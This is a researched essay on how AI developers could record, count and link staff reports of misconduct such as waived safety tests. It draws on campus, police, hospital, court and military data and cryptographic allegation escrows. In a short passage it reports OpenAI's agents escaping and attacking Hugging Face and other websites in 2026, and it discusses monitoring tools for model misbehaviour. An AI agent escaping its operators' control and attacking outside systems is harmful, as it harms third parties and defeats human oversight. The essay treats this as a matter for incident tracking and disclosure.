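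No court or university had ruled on many of these allegations. The sample is also far from random, because journalists are more likely to write about a professor with five accusers than about one with a single accuser, which would make repeat offenders look more common than they are. The data could also undercount repeat offenders, because a professor whose employer dealt with earlier complaints quietly may appear as a first offender. Cantalupo and Kidder compare their cases to the tip of an iceberg and accept that nobody knows how well they represent the rest.

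A committee at the University of California examined 141 cases of alleged sexual misconduct by faculty from 2012 to 2015. The university closed 107 of them without a formal investigation, either because it found the complaint unsubstantiated or because it used some form of early or alternative resolution. It investigated the other 34 and substantiated 11. The committee didn't separate the unsubstantiated complaints from those resolved informally, so we can't tell how many of the 107 cases involved misconduct.

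The US Department of Justice has treated poor record-keeping as a failing in itself. In 2016 it found three instances in which the University of New Mexico had not adequately investigated evidence of a pattern of behaviour by one person. It told the university to "keep full and accurate records of complaints to identify repeat offenders".

The Catholic Church in the United States had records of sexual abuse by priests, but nobody had compiled them into a national total. In 2002 its bishops set up a review board, which commissioned John Jay College's *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors* (2004). According to John Jay College, nearly every diocese took part, together covering 97% of diocesan priests. The dioceses filled in surveys from their own files, and the researchers, led by Terry, did not see the names of the priests or dioceses. The study produced the first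 national tally, which The Christian Century's *Data bite* (2004) reported as 4,392 accused priests and 10,667 victims. The college had rushed the first version of the study to meet a deadline and later revised it.

That is an average of 2.4 victims per accused priest, so some priests must have had several. But the average could be the same whether most priests had two or three victims or most had one and a few had dozens. The totals also don't include when each diocese learned of each victim. If most complaints arrived decades after the abuse, a better register would have prevented less of it than a reader might infer from the totals.

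### The dispute over serial offenders

Researchers disagree about how concentrated sexual offending is. NSVRC, a US resource centre on sexual violence, summarises the serial perpetration hypothesis as the claim that a small number of men commit the vast majority of rapes over a long period. David Lisak and Paul Miller's 2002 article on men who had committed rape without being caught is a central work in this debate.

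In *Trajectory Analysis of the Campus Serial Rapist Assumption* (2015), Swartout, Koss and colleagues challenged the serial-predator hypothesis. They used survey answers from two groups of male students to estimate how each man's likelihood of committing rape changed through high school and college, then looked for men whose likelihood changed in similar ways. They concluded that an exclusive emphasis on serial predators was "misguided" and that prevention should begin before college.

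Tracy (2015), in *Methodological Critique*, disputed the statistical analysis behind the claim that most campus rapists offend for only a limited time. Hopper, Lisak and Tracy (2016), in *An Initial Critical Response to Swartout et al.’s (2015) paper*, also distinguished "serial" from "repeat" rapists. Lisak was defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is important because a man who rapes three women in one year and then stops has three victims, even though he did not offend throughout college.

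Hopper (2016), in *What Does the “Derivation Dataset” Used in Swartout et al. 2015*, explains that, for the second group of students, he and his colleagues could obtain only five yes-or-no answers per man, one for each survey. The data therefore can't distinguish a man who committed one rape in a survey period from a man who committed three.

For a reporting channel, whether an offender has more than one victim matters more than how many years he offends for. Both sides accept that some men have more than one, but the share of all offences these men commit remains uncertain. If it is small, a case register will help with only a small part of the problem, and a company should put more effort into preventing first offences and dealing properly with single reports.

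None of this research shows how many managers at AI developers repeatedly skip safety tests. Their motives are different, since a manager who waives a test may be trying to meet a deadline his bosses set. If that pressure is constant, repeat waivers might be common, but the pressure would also affect other managers. A register that showed one waiver each by ten managers would point to a problem with the deadlines rather than with any of the ten.

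### Do complaints predict later misconduct?

A register of old complaints could be useless for identifying who will cause trouble next. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2019), Rozema and Schanzenbach used more than 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers over 13 years to test whether officers with many allegations later cost the city more in civil rights lawsuits. Their method, empirical Bayes, pulls an officer's estimated complaint rate towards the average when there is little information about the officer, so that a couple of unlucky encounters don't make the officer look dangerous.

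They found a strong relationship, particularly for the officers with the worst records. The worst 1% generated almost five times as many payouts and over four times as much in damages. Officers with many civilian allegations were also more likely to face allegations from their supervisors, so it is less likely that the complaints merely reflected hostility from the public. The Institute for Policy Research's *Good Cop, Bad Cop* gives the example of Jason Van Dyke, the officer indicted for the murder of Laquan McDonald. He had received more than 20 civilian allegations since 2000, which put him among the worst 3% of the force.

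If "five times" is a comparison with the average officer, the worst 1% account for only about 5% of payouts. A different analysis, quoted in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, concludes that removing predictably problematic officers would probably not reduce complaints much, and recommends designing early warning systems mainly to deter misconduct.

Formal findings seem to deter misconduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023), in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, found that officers committed less misconduct after the authorities upheld an allegation against them. They found no sign that this happened because the officers had moved to desk jobs or were doing less police work. A company that settles every concern with a private conversation may therefore lose this deterrent as well as the record, because the accused never faces a finding of wrongdoing.

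Chicago's figures come from a large police force, where members of the public file thousands of complaints a year. An AI developer may receive a few dozen reports from colleagues who worry about their careers, which is far too few for a statistical model. It doesn't need a model, because a compliance officer can read every earlier complaint about a manager in an afternoon, as long as someone has written them down.

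### The case for informal routes

Some people will report informally or not at all. Cantalupo and Kidder list reasons why a graduate student might refuse to take part in a disciplinary hearing against a professor, including his power over her, fear of reprisals, cross-examination by his lawyer, a high standard of proof, her mental health and the need to finish her degree. An AI researcher who depends on her manager for interesting projects and a reference has some of the same reasons. If the only option is a formal investigation, she may say nothing, and the company will have no record of her concern and no chance to help her.

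Starting a formal case when the reporter doesn't want one also creates problems. At McDaniel College in Maryland, administrators filed a disciplinary case against a professor although the alleged victim wanted to remain anonymous. The professor sued, and in 2017 a federal court left it to a jury to decide whether the college had followed its handbook.

Informal conversations can also solve problems early. If the engineer's manager honestly misunderstood the testing rules, his boss can explain them over coffee. A formal investigation might take weeks and leave the manager more interested in defending himself than in fixing the mistake. Informal talk is even more valuable for AI safety concerns, which often don't involve accusing anyone.

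The company can let people talk informally, for these reasons, and still keep a record of what they said. The boss could fix the problem over coffee and then send compliance a three-line note with the date, the name of the model and the reason the manager gave. The note needn't name the engineer or start an investigation, but if two more notes about the same manager arrived later, compliance would have grounds to open one.

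People may confide less if they know that somebody is taking notes. In the worked example, the probability of a report would have to fall by almost two thirds, from 0.3 to about 0.1, before a central register did as badly at spotting two reports as ten separate handlers. But the company would then also miss about two thirds of the individual problems that it could have solved with a conversation, which may be too many. A sensible company would try the notes in one division first and check whether people there stop raising concerns.

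Notes can also be unfair to the accused, who may never learn that the notes exist. Technical systems that keep a report sealed until a second one arrives would reduce this problem, though they also have weaknesses.

### The complaints about Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had to piece together a pattern in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who made the decision, gave the fullest public account in a podcast interview in May 2024.

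Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, for example. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board took so long to act because Altman always had a convenient excuse that played down its concerns. Each excuse may have been good enough on its own, as with the manager's three waivers.

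Other people's complaints then changed the board's view. Zeff (2024) reported that in October 2023 two executives told the directors they couldn't trust Altman and showed them screenshots of what they described as lying and manipulation. The executives used the phrase "psychological abuse" and said they did not believe he could or would change, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. The board dismissed him weeks later.

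Toner added that both executives had since tried to play down what they told the board. They may have regretted exaggerating, or worried about their positions once Altman returned. Either way, the screenshots were valuable because they didn't depend on what the executives were willing to repeat later.

Altman did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the interview, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster* (2024). OpenAI referred journalists to a statement by Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board. Windows Central reported that Taylor said the company was disappointed by Toner's remarks and pointed to a review of the dismissal that WilmerHale carried out with a board committee. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that he did not address her specific claims.

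Toner, who gave this account, lost her seat in the dispute and had an interest in justifying the decision. The directors were also judging complaints about a man who they believed had misled them personally. A chief executive who deals with a board for years will sometimes forget to mention things, and a list of those omissions can look like a pattern of deceit if nobody counts the times he was open. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the screenshots and his explanations.

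The case shows that separate complaints can change a decision once the same people see them together, but that this may happen only after directors have spent years weighing one incident at a time. It can't show that a register would have led to an earlier decision, or how often executives at other AI developers mislead their boards.

Many employees supported Altman's return. According to Transformer, Toner attributed this to fear, saying they had seen him retaliate against critics. But at least some may have supported him simply because they had never seen the evidence. The board had compared the complaints in private and then told staff only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". A dated list of the disputed statements, with his explanation for each, would have let the directors present a specific case that Altman could answer.

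## How many incidents go uncounted when concerns are handled informally?

The board of the engineer's company might ask the compliance office how often managers waived required safety tests last year. If the office's log shows 12 reports, the real number of waivers could be close to 12 or many times higher, depending on how many were logged.

### Where incidents drop out

An incident can go uncounted at four points. It may go unnoticed, for example because only the manager knew that a test was due. Someone may notice it and say nothing. Someone may mention it to a boss who deals with it and writes nothing down. Or the company may log it under the wrong heading, as when compliance staff file a deliberate waiver as a concern about a model.

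The table shows how 200 waivers that staff noticed could shrink to 9 in the company's misconduct figures. It assumes that staff raise 30% of the waivers with anyone, that 20% of those concerns become formal reports, and that compliance files a quarter of the reports as safety concerns instead of misconduct.

| Stage | Waivers lost | Waivers left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the waiver | Unknown | 200 |
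| They raise it with someone | 140 | 60 |
| It becomes a formal report | 48 | 12 |
| Compliance files it as misconduct | 3 | 9 |

Almost three times as many cases go unlogged because staff stay silent as because they raise concerns informally, but logging every concern raised would add more to the log than getting everyone to speak up. If the company logged all 60 concerns that staff raised, the log would grow fivefold. If everyone who noticed a waiver spoke up, but still only 20% of concerns became formal reports, the log would contain 40. The two rates multiply, so raising the lower one to 100% increases the total more.

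I made up these percentages for illustration, and no AI developer has published real ones. The board can't infer the total number of waivers from the log either, because twelve reports could also mean that staff noticed only 15 waivers and formally reported 80% of them.

### What the federal courts don't write down

The US federal courts keep few records of their informal complaint route, although it is popular with staff. Staff with a complaint can ask for confidential advice, request help resolving the dispute (through mediation, for instance), or file a formal complaint. GAO's *Federal Judiciary* (2024), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 161 requests for help and formal complaints over three years, or about two a year for every 1,000 employees.

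The courts had no figures for confidential advice. All the regional directors of workplace relations told GAO that they received calls seeking it, and a judiciary working group had found that they spent more time giving advice than on anything else. The courts also did not collect data on complaints that staff took directly to a manager or judge. GAO concluded that the judiciary "may be undercounting the number of reported workplace misconduct incidents".

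Court officials replied that the advice is confidential and that collecting detailed data might discourage people from asking for it. GAO answered that formal complaints are also confidential, yet the courts collect data on them. This is only partly convincing, because people who phone for advice may not have accepted that there will be a record, as people who file complaints have. The officials were considering counting only the number of people who ask for advice. That would show how many people use the informal route, but not how many people they are complaining about, since fifty callers could all be complaining about the same person.

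GAO could not say how many cases were missing from the courts' records, because it had no independent data to check the records against. The judiciary surveyed its employees in early 2023 but had not finalised the results by May 2024.

In GAO's figures, the total also depends on what is counted. The 161 claims contained 566 allegations. Separately, the courts counted 17 misconduct complaints against judges from nine employees, because they count a complaint against three judges as three complaints. An AI developer would also have to choose what to count if two engineers reported one waiver that affected three models.

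*Judicial system fails at policing workplace misconduct, study finds* (Johnson, 2024) describes a study that found the courts had no central system for tracking misconduct and kept few records on most complaints. The judiciary is more positive, stating on its website, U.S. Courts, that GAO and a second research team both validated its overall approach. Both descriptions could be fair, because a complaints procedure can work well for the people who use it but provide no information about those who don't.

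### What hospitals missed

Hospitals are easier to study because staff keep a medical record for every patient, whether or not anyone reports a problem. Researchers can look for harm in those records and then check whether the hospital's reporting system contains a report of it.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked 293 known cases of patient harm against hospitals' incident reports. The patients had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older Americans. The hospitals had incident reports for 40 of the cases, or about 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious cases, in which the patient died or was permanently disabled.

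According to hospital administrators, staff probably did not consider 62% of all the cases reportable. Often there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not this time. The administrators suspected that staff were short of time or thought a colleague would file the report.

The study attributes unreported harm mainly to a failure to recognise it as reportable, and then to silence. It doesn't measure how often staff handled harm informally. A nurse may well have told a doctor about a bad reaction to a drug, and the doctor may have treated it without either of them filing a report. The administrators were also explaining other people's behaviour after the fact.

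Training seems to help with recognition. Falls are a common focus of hospital safety work, and staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but they reported just 1 of 17 catheter-related cases. None of the hospitals whose administrators the inspectors interviewed had a list of events that staff must report. However, people can recognise an event and still not report it. A September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay.

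Hospital staff entered 11 of the 40 reported cases of harm into a department's own system, such as one for tracking infections, and the central safety staff often learned of them only from a later summary. An AI developer's compliance office could similarly miss a waiver that the security team logs in its own database.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 of 266 cases, or 35%, and had missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, so the true capture rate was between 35% and 51%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

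*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers searched each record for clues, such as an order for an antidote, then read further to see whether the patient had been harmed. A doctor checked their conclusions. Together, the three methods found 393 cases of harm. The reviewers found 354 of them, a program that scanned billing and diagnosis codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

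The three numbers add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same case or the researchers credited each case to only one method. If they credited each case only once, staff may have reported more than 4. But in a separate check at one of the hospitals, the voluntary system identified none of the patients who had suffered harm. The hospitals had strong safety programmes, so poor management is an unlikely explanation for the low reporting. The researchers did not examine why staff hadn't reported.

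| Study | Compared with | Share of cases on record | Main reason given for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2024 | Nothing independent | Unknown | Informal advice and complaints to managers |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Medical records | 14% | Staff did not see the harm as reportable |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Medical records | 35% to 51% | Narrow definitions of harm |
| Classen and colleagues, 2011 | Medical records | About 1% | Not studied |

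None of these studies therefore measured both the gap and informal handling, and the one that attributed the gap to informal handling could not measure it. To tell incidents that were handled informally from those that were never mentioned, researchers would need to ask the people who noticed them whether they told anyone, ideally in a survey that protects their answers.

### When a higher count is good news

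Suppose the engineer's company trains its staff to recognise and report waivers. The next year they notice 150 waivers instead of 200, raise concerns about 40% of them, and formally report 40% of those concerns. The log now contains 24 reports, twice as many as before, although staff noticed a quarter fewer waivers. A director who saw only the log might think waivers had become more common and cancel the training.

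Hospitals may have recorded more than twice as much harm to Medicare patients in October 2018 as in October 2008, even though care had probably become slightly safer. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in the first month and about a quarter did in the second. Over the same decade, the share of cases that hospitals captured rose from 14% to at least 35%. Assuming one case per harmed patient, hospitals would have recorded about 38 cases per 1,000 patients in the first month and at least 88 in the second.

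Part of that increase comes from a change in method. The first study looked only at incident reporting systems, while the second also included other ways of detecting harm, such as automated patient monitoring.

Federal court staff made 106 allegations in fiscal year 2021 and 336 in 2022. Officials suggested to GAO that training had taught people about their options, that trust had improved, or that more people had returned to the office after the pandemic. Only the first two explanations would be good news, but nobody had the data to determine which was correct.

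### Counting waivers at an AI developer

The hospital percentages shouldn't be applied to AI developers. A nurse who reports an infection usually isn't accusing anyone, while an engineer who reports a waiver may be accusing her boss, so staff at an AI company could be less likely to report what they see. But a missing test is easier to recognise than a drug reaction that looks like part of an illness. AI developers can still use the same method of comparing the log with a source that doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

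The count also depends on how a company defines a report. Anthropic doesn't treat informal conversations as reports, so they could be left out of the quarterly figures its board receives unless someone turns them into reports. The board could also ask for the number of informal questions about possible breaches, with the subject of each but no names. If staff asked 40 questions about missing tests and filed two reports, the directors would have good reason to ask what happened to the other 38. The two figures should stay separate because some of the questions would turn out to be misunderstandings.

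At OpenAI, the directors would need to see safety concerns and misconduct reports side by side, because a waiver could appear in either category.

An outside reviewer could help to estimate how many waivers the log misses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. Say the company has 12 waivers in its log and the reviewer, working separately, finds 20, of which 4 are also in the log. The log then contains a fifth of the waivers the reviewer found. If it contains a fifth of all waivers, the total is about 60:

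12 × 20 ÷ 4 = 60

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to find a waiver whether or not it is in the log. In practice, the most blatant waivers will probably be both logged and found by the reviewer, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also unstable because the numbers are small. An overlap of 3 instead of 4 would raise it to 80. But even a rough estimate would be more useful to the board than the log alone.

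### What automatic logs can count

System logs are AI developers' equivalent of the medical record. They can show which model ran, when and under whose account, which tools it used, and which internet addresses it tried to reach. They can also show when each test finished, so a program that compared the entries would find all three of the manager's waivers from the earlier example, even if nobody had noticed them.

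The program couldn't determine whether the manager had a good reason, so someone would still need to ask him. It would also accept a completed test that was badly designed. A researcher's worry that a new model is too good at hacking wouldn't appear in the logs unless she wrote it down. A company still depends on people to report problems like these.

Counting how often a model misbehaves is harder than counting missing tests, because somebody has to decide in advance what misbehaviour looks like in a log. In the hospital research, a similar choice greatly affected how many cases were found. In the detailed check that Classen and colleagues ran at one hospital, the program that scanned codes identified only 5.8% of the patients who had suffered harm. A program with a much longer list of codes identified 46.6%, but also wrongly flagged about 10% of unharmed patients.

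False alarms become a bigger problem when incidents are rare. If a program as accurate as the longer list checked 1,000 runs of an AI model, 10 of which contained a real incident, it would catch about 5 and wrongly flag about 98 other runs. A reviewer would have to read about 20 flagged runs for each real incident found. Monitoring tools for AI models may be much more accurate than this, but a developer that publishes a count of incidents should also say how many incidents its tools are likely to miss and how many flags its staff never read.

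An incident can appear in a log without anyone noticing it. If OpenAI overlooked signs of its agents' escape before the Hugging Face attack, as California's Attorney General alleges, the company may have had evidence of the escape without recording it as an incident.

### Incidents that outsiders found first

Several incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in 2026 only after someone outside the company found or announced them. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, list the attack on Hugging Face and later revelations about a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government agency websites. They say OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators discovered it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

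These cases are evidence that incidents go undisclosed to the public, not that informal handling keeps them out of a company's own records. If OpenAI had logged an incident properly and then not announced it, its internal count would be correct even though the public count was too low, and a better reporting channel for staff wouldn't change that. A company could also publish every incident in its log and still omit those that staff had handled informally.

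A company may also disclose an incident late because it didn't know about it. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On that timeline, OpenAI wasn't hiding a known attack when Hugging Face went public, although perhaps it should have known sooner. The incident that Koch and his co-authors say OpenAI kept quiet for weeks would be a clearer case of withholding.

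Hospitals have both failed to record incidents and failed to report ones they recorded. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier study in which the inspector general found that hospitals reported only 1% of harm cases to state authorities, although about 12% met the states' criteria. The hospitals' own systems had missed most of the cases they should have reported, so ignorance explains the underreporting better than concealment does. But in a later sample, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 cases they had captured and were required to report under federal or state rules. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that even a legal duty to disclose doesn't guarantee that outsiders hear about a recorded incident.

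AI developers could make the cause of each delay much clearer by publishing four dates: when their systems first recorded the incident, when an employee first noticed it, when the company told those affected, and when it told the public. A long gap between the first two dates would suggest poor monitoring. If staff noticed the incident months before compliance opened a case, someone should find out whom they told.

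## Can separate reports about the same person be linked without exposing anyone?

Three people may each notice that a manager waived a required safety test, and each may tell someone different. The simplest way to link their reports is for one office to record every report and check whether the accused person has been named before. If staff don't trust any office to do this, software can keep the reports sealed until two of them concern the same person. A company that only wants to know how common a problem is can use a survey that protects each person's answer by adding random errors. These methods reduce the risk of exposing someone but can't remove it, because once a company acts on two linked reports, the accused has reason to wonder who wrote them.

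### A restricted case register

A case register is a central record of reports that a few people can search by the person or decision the reports concern. For the first waiver, the entry could contain the date, the manager's staff number, the model, the missing test, what the engineer saw and the reason the manager gave. A staff number is more reliable than a name, because people misspell names. The engineer's name could go in a separate file, so a compliance officer who looks up the manager would learn that somebody reported a waiver in March, but not who.

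Two or three compliance officers could have permission to search the register, along with someone who answers to the board, in case a report concerns compliance itself. They would search it only when a new report arrives, and the system would record each search. Without these limits, an executive could ask a friend in compliance to look up his name. Managers who decide on promotions shouldn't have access, since they would be tempted to hold an unproven complaint against someone.

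Each entry needs a status, such as "not investigated", "not substantiated" or "substantiated". An uninvestigated entry can justify a closer look at a new report, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the new report is true. If compliance receives two reports of waivers and reads the test logs for both, its finding should rest on the logs, not the number of complaints. Unproven entries should expire, because a manager can't easily defend himself against a complaint about a conversation from eight years ago.

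The main weakness of a register is that somebody reads every report as soon as it arrives, so the engineer has to trust that person. A court could also order the company to hand over the register.

### The US military's register

Since August 2019, the US armed forces have run Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH), a restricted register of sexual assault suspects. It is mainly for people who don't want to start an investigation. Since 2024 it has also accepted entries from people who have filed no official report.

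The military's Sexual Assault Prevention and Response Office (SAPRO) runs the programme's support side. Its *Procedures for the Catch a Serial Offender (CATCH) Program*, last updated in November 2025, explain each step. A support worker gives the reporter a one-time password, which she can use to log in from her own phone. She enters whatever she knows, such as the suspect's name, rank, phone number or social media username, and the date and place of the assault. One completed field is enough. At least every 30 days, investigators at headquarters, rather than at her base, compare her entry with other entries and with criminal investigations. The entry stays active for ten years.

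When the investigators find a possible match, a second office checks that the reporter hasn't been matched with a report of her own, such as an ordinary one she filed later about the same assault. A trained staff member then tells her how many other victims there are and whether the match was with another entry or an investigation. He may add the year and place of the other case, but he won't give her the suspect's name if she didn't supply it. She can still decline to take part, and the military respects her refusal even if the match points to a serial offender.

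CATCH received 572 submissions in the year to September 2025 and produced 48 matches, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Since its launch, it has received 3,571 submissions and produced 203 matches, or about one match for every 18 submissions, compared with one for every 12 in the latest year. The latest rate may be higher because each new entry can be compared with more earlier ones, although the military also widened the rules on who could submit.

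Serial offenders could be common despite the low match rate. The Department of War estimates from a survey that 20,492 active-duty members experienced unwanted sexual contact in the same year, and the 572 submissions equal about 3% of that number. If every offender had two victims and one of them made a submission, the chance that the other had also made one would be about 3%. Submissions are also matched with criminal investigations, which raises the total number of matches somewhat.

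The department's account of the programme gives no figures for what happened after a match, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it contacted agreed to take part in an investigation, or whether any offender was punished as a result.

An AI developer could copy the check for self-matches and the separation between the people who support the reporter and those who search for matches. The rule that the reporter decides what happens after a match suits harassment, because she is the one who was harmed. It suits a waived safety test less well, because the danger is to other people and the company may have to act whether or not she agrees.

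### Reports that stay sealed until a second one arrives

The first person to accuse someone powerful may not be believed, and must face the accused alone if nobody else comes forward. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ayres and Unkovic proposed a way to reduce this risk. A victim of harassment gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, with instructions to pass it to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same individual. They also discuss using this arrangement for corporate whistleblowing.

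An allegation escrow holds a report sealed until a set condition is met, so the first reporter takes much less risk than with a register. But the company learns nothing from her until somebody else reports the same person.

Callisto, a US non-profit, built an escrow for students reporting sexual assault. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) says it covered 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. The paper cites Callisto's figures that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and that the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4. But people who visit a reporting website are more likely to be considering a report already, so the escrow may have caused only part of the difference.

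*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version for use in other industries. In a Callisto survey of more than 200 college survivors, most considered reporting worthwhile only if they knew they were not the assailant's only victim. The paper relies on an estimate that repeat offenders commit 90% of college sexual assaults. Researchers dispute how concentrated these offences are, and an escrow will produce fewer matches if the true share is lower.

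### How two reports can unlock each other

A reporter who uses a human intermediary has to trust that person not to read her report, lose it or tell the accused. Callisto's design encrypts each report so that no one can open it until a second report names the same person. It hides the key in a straight line, and each report about that person supplies one point on the line. Many lines pass through any one point, so it takes two reports to identify the line and recover the key.

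Suppose the key that opens the reports about the engineer's manager is 7. The software hides it in the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, where 7 is the value at x = 0. It does the arithmetic modulo 11, so it divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder. For the engineer, the software uses x = 2. It calculates 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, so her report carries the point (2, 2). For the researcher who reports the second waiver, it uses x = 5. It calculates 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0, so her report carries the point (5, 0).

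Someone who steals only the engineer's point learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits that point with exactly one slope. For example, a key of 7 fits with a slope of 3, a key of 0 with a slope of 1, and a key of 1 with a slope of 6.

Anyone who has both points can find the slope by subtracting one equation from the other:

(key + 5 × slope) − (key + 2 × slope) = 0 − 2

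3 × slope = −2, which is the same as 9 modulo 11

The slope is therefore 3. Putting it back into the engineer's equation gives a key of 2 − 6 = −4, which is the same as 7 modulo 11.

The real system uses a prime number with 78 digits instead of 11, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. It also has to give the same line to two reporters who have never met. Rajan and colleagues' system therefore calculates the line from something that identifies the accused, such as an email address, a phone number or the address of a social media profile. The reporter's browser scrambles this identifier with the help of a server that holds a secret number but never receives the identifier itself. The same identifier always gives the same result, which the browser uses to calculate the slope, the key and a tag.

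The browser then encrypts the report and sends it to Callisto's database with the tag. The database can match equal tags but cannot identify the person they refer to. The browser also encrypts the reporter's point so that only certain lawyers can read it, and they need two different points to work out the key. The system calculates x from the reporter's account, so a second report from her about the same person produces the same point and does not help the lawyers find the key.

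After a match, each reporter gets a lawyer, who helps her consider her options and may put her in touch with the other reporter. Callisto uses lawyers because US law protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients. Its staff never hold a key that opens the reports, so a court order to Callisto would produce only unreadable data.

The server's secret number is the weakest part of this design. A thief who obtained both it and the database could scramble every likely identifier and look for matching tags. Callisto therefore splits the number between two servers with different administrators and limits how quickly anyone can make requests. These precautions would matter even more at an AI developer with 3,000 staff, because a thief would have only 3,000 work email addresses to try.

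### Dividing the trust further

Arun and colleagues point out that Callisto's key server still receives the identity of the person making a report, though not the name of the accused. If the accused gained access to the server and saw that someone had logged in the day after an incident, he could probably guess what she had written.

In one proposed design, several independent organisations hold pieces of each report, and an attacker who controls fewer than half of them learns nothing. The company would register all its employees on their first day, so that signing up gives no clue that someone plans to complain. The organisations would also file dummy reports at random times to hide the real ones.

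Reporters can each choose the minimum number of matching reports, including their own, that must open together. Suppose three people accuse the same executive and choose minimums of two, three and five. Nothing opens, because the third person's report can't open with fewer than five, which leaves only two reports, and the second person requires three. If a fourth person accuses the executive and also chooses three, the first, second and fourth reports open together, and the third stays sealed.

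Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want at least 50 matching reports before their own is unsealed. That could make sense for wrongdoing that affects a whole workforce. At an AI developer, only five people might know about a skipped test, so a threshold of 50 would keep the report sealed forever.

Callisto's designers reject several of these ideas. They think that people find it hard to trust a group of organisations when nobody is clearly responsible, and that it is unreasonable to ask someone in distress to choose a number. They also object that whoever registers users in advance knows who is likely to use the service. That objection largely doesn't apply if the company registers everyone, but this requires the company to take part, and staff may question its motives.

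*Cryptography for #MeToo* describes another design, WhoToo, which aims to keep the accused's identity confidential as well and to make false accusations traceable. Arun and colleagues criticise it for using the same threshold for everyone and for needing more computation as reports accumulate.

These papers show that the mathematics of escrow can work, but not how often escrows have stopped offenders, and none tests an escrow at an AI developer.

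### Psst's escrow for technology workers

The Psst Safe is the closest existing service to an escrow for AI staff. It accepts information from people who work in technology or for US government bodies, but it is outside the companies, so it can't replace an internal channel. Psst describes it as a vault for information that insiders think the public should know about. Insiders can submit information without having the whole story or being certain that anything is wrong.

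A depositor can ask for a lawyer right away or only after someone else deposits related information. Psst aims to respond to immediate requests within five days. When two deposits match, its lawyers contact each person separately and don't tell either who the other is. Depositors can stay anonymous if they supply an address that doesn't identify them. Psst warns them not to use a work device or network.

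The first version of the Safe matches deposits by company and area of work, which it leaves unencrypted. Nobody has to name a culprit, but the matching is imprecise. If the engineer chose "security" and the researcher chose "safety testing", Psst might not connect their accounts of the same manager. Two people who both chose "safety testing" might be worried about different models.

Psst's legal team holds the key that opens the deposits, so depositors have to trust its promise not to read the deposits without permission. TIME reported that Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder and legal director, had outlined a version in which secure language models would do the matching, so that even she would see nothing before a match. Such models might recognise that "skipped test" and "waived evaluation" mean the same thing, but they would have to read the text to compare it, so depositors would have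 to trust whoever runs the models instead.

In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab explains how it used Psst's experience with whistleblowers to build technical infrastructure for the Safe. Psst gives no figures for deposits or matches in its answers to common questions, so it is hard to judge how well the Safe works. Psst also sends most disputes about a toxic manager or individual discrimination to employment lawyers and worker groups, so a researcher whose manager harasses her would probably need another service.

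### Counting without knowing who answered yes

A company may want to know how common harassment or waived tests are, even if it can't yet tell who is responsible. If it asks its staff, they may fear that their manager will see their answers. Hard garbling protects them by automatically changing a random share of "no" answers to "yes". If the answers leak, anyone recorded as answering "yes" can plausibly say that the computer changed their answer.

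Suppose a company asks 100 people whether their manager has waived a required test, and 10 truthfully answer yes. The system changes 20% of the 90 "no" answers, or 18, so it records 28 "yes" answers. The company knows the share it changed and can work backwards:

(0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10

The true rate is 10%. Of the 28 people recorded as saying "yes", only 10 actually said it, so any one of them probably said no.

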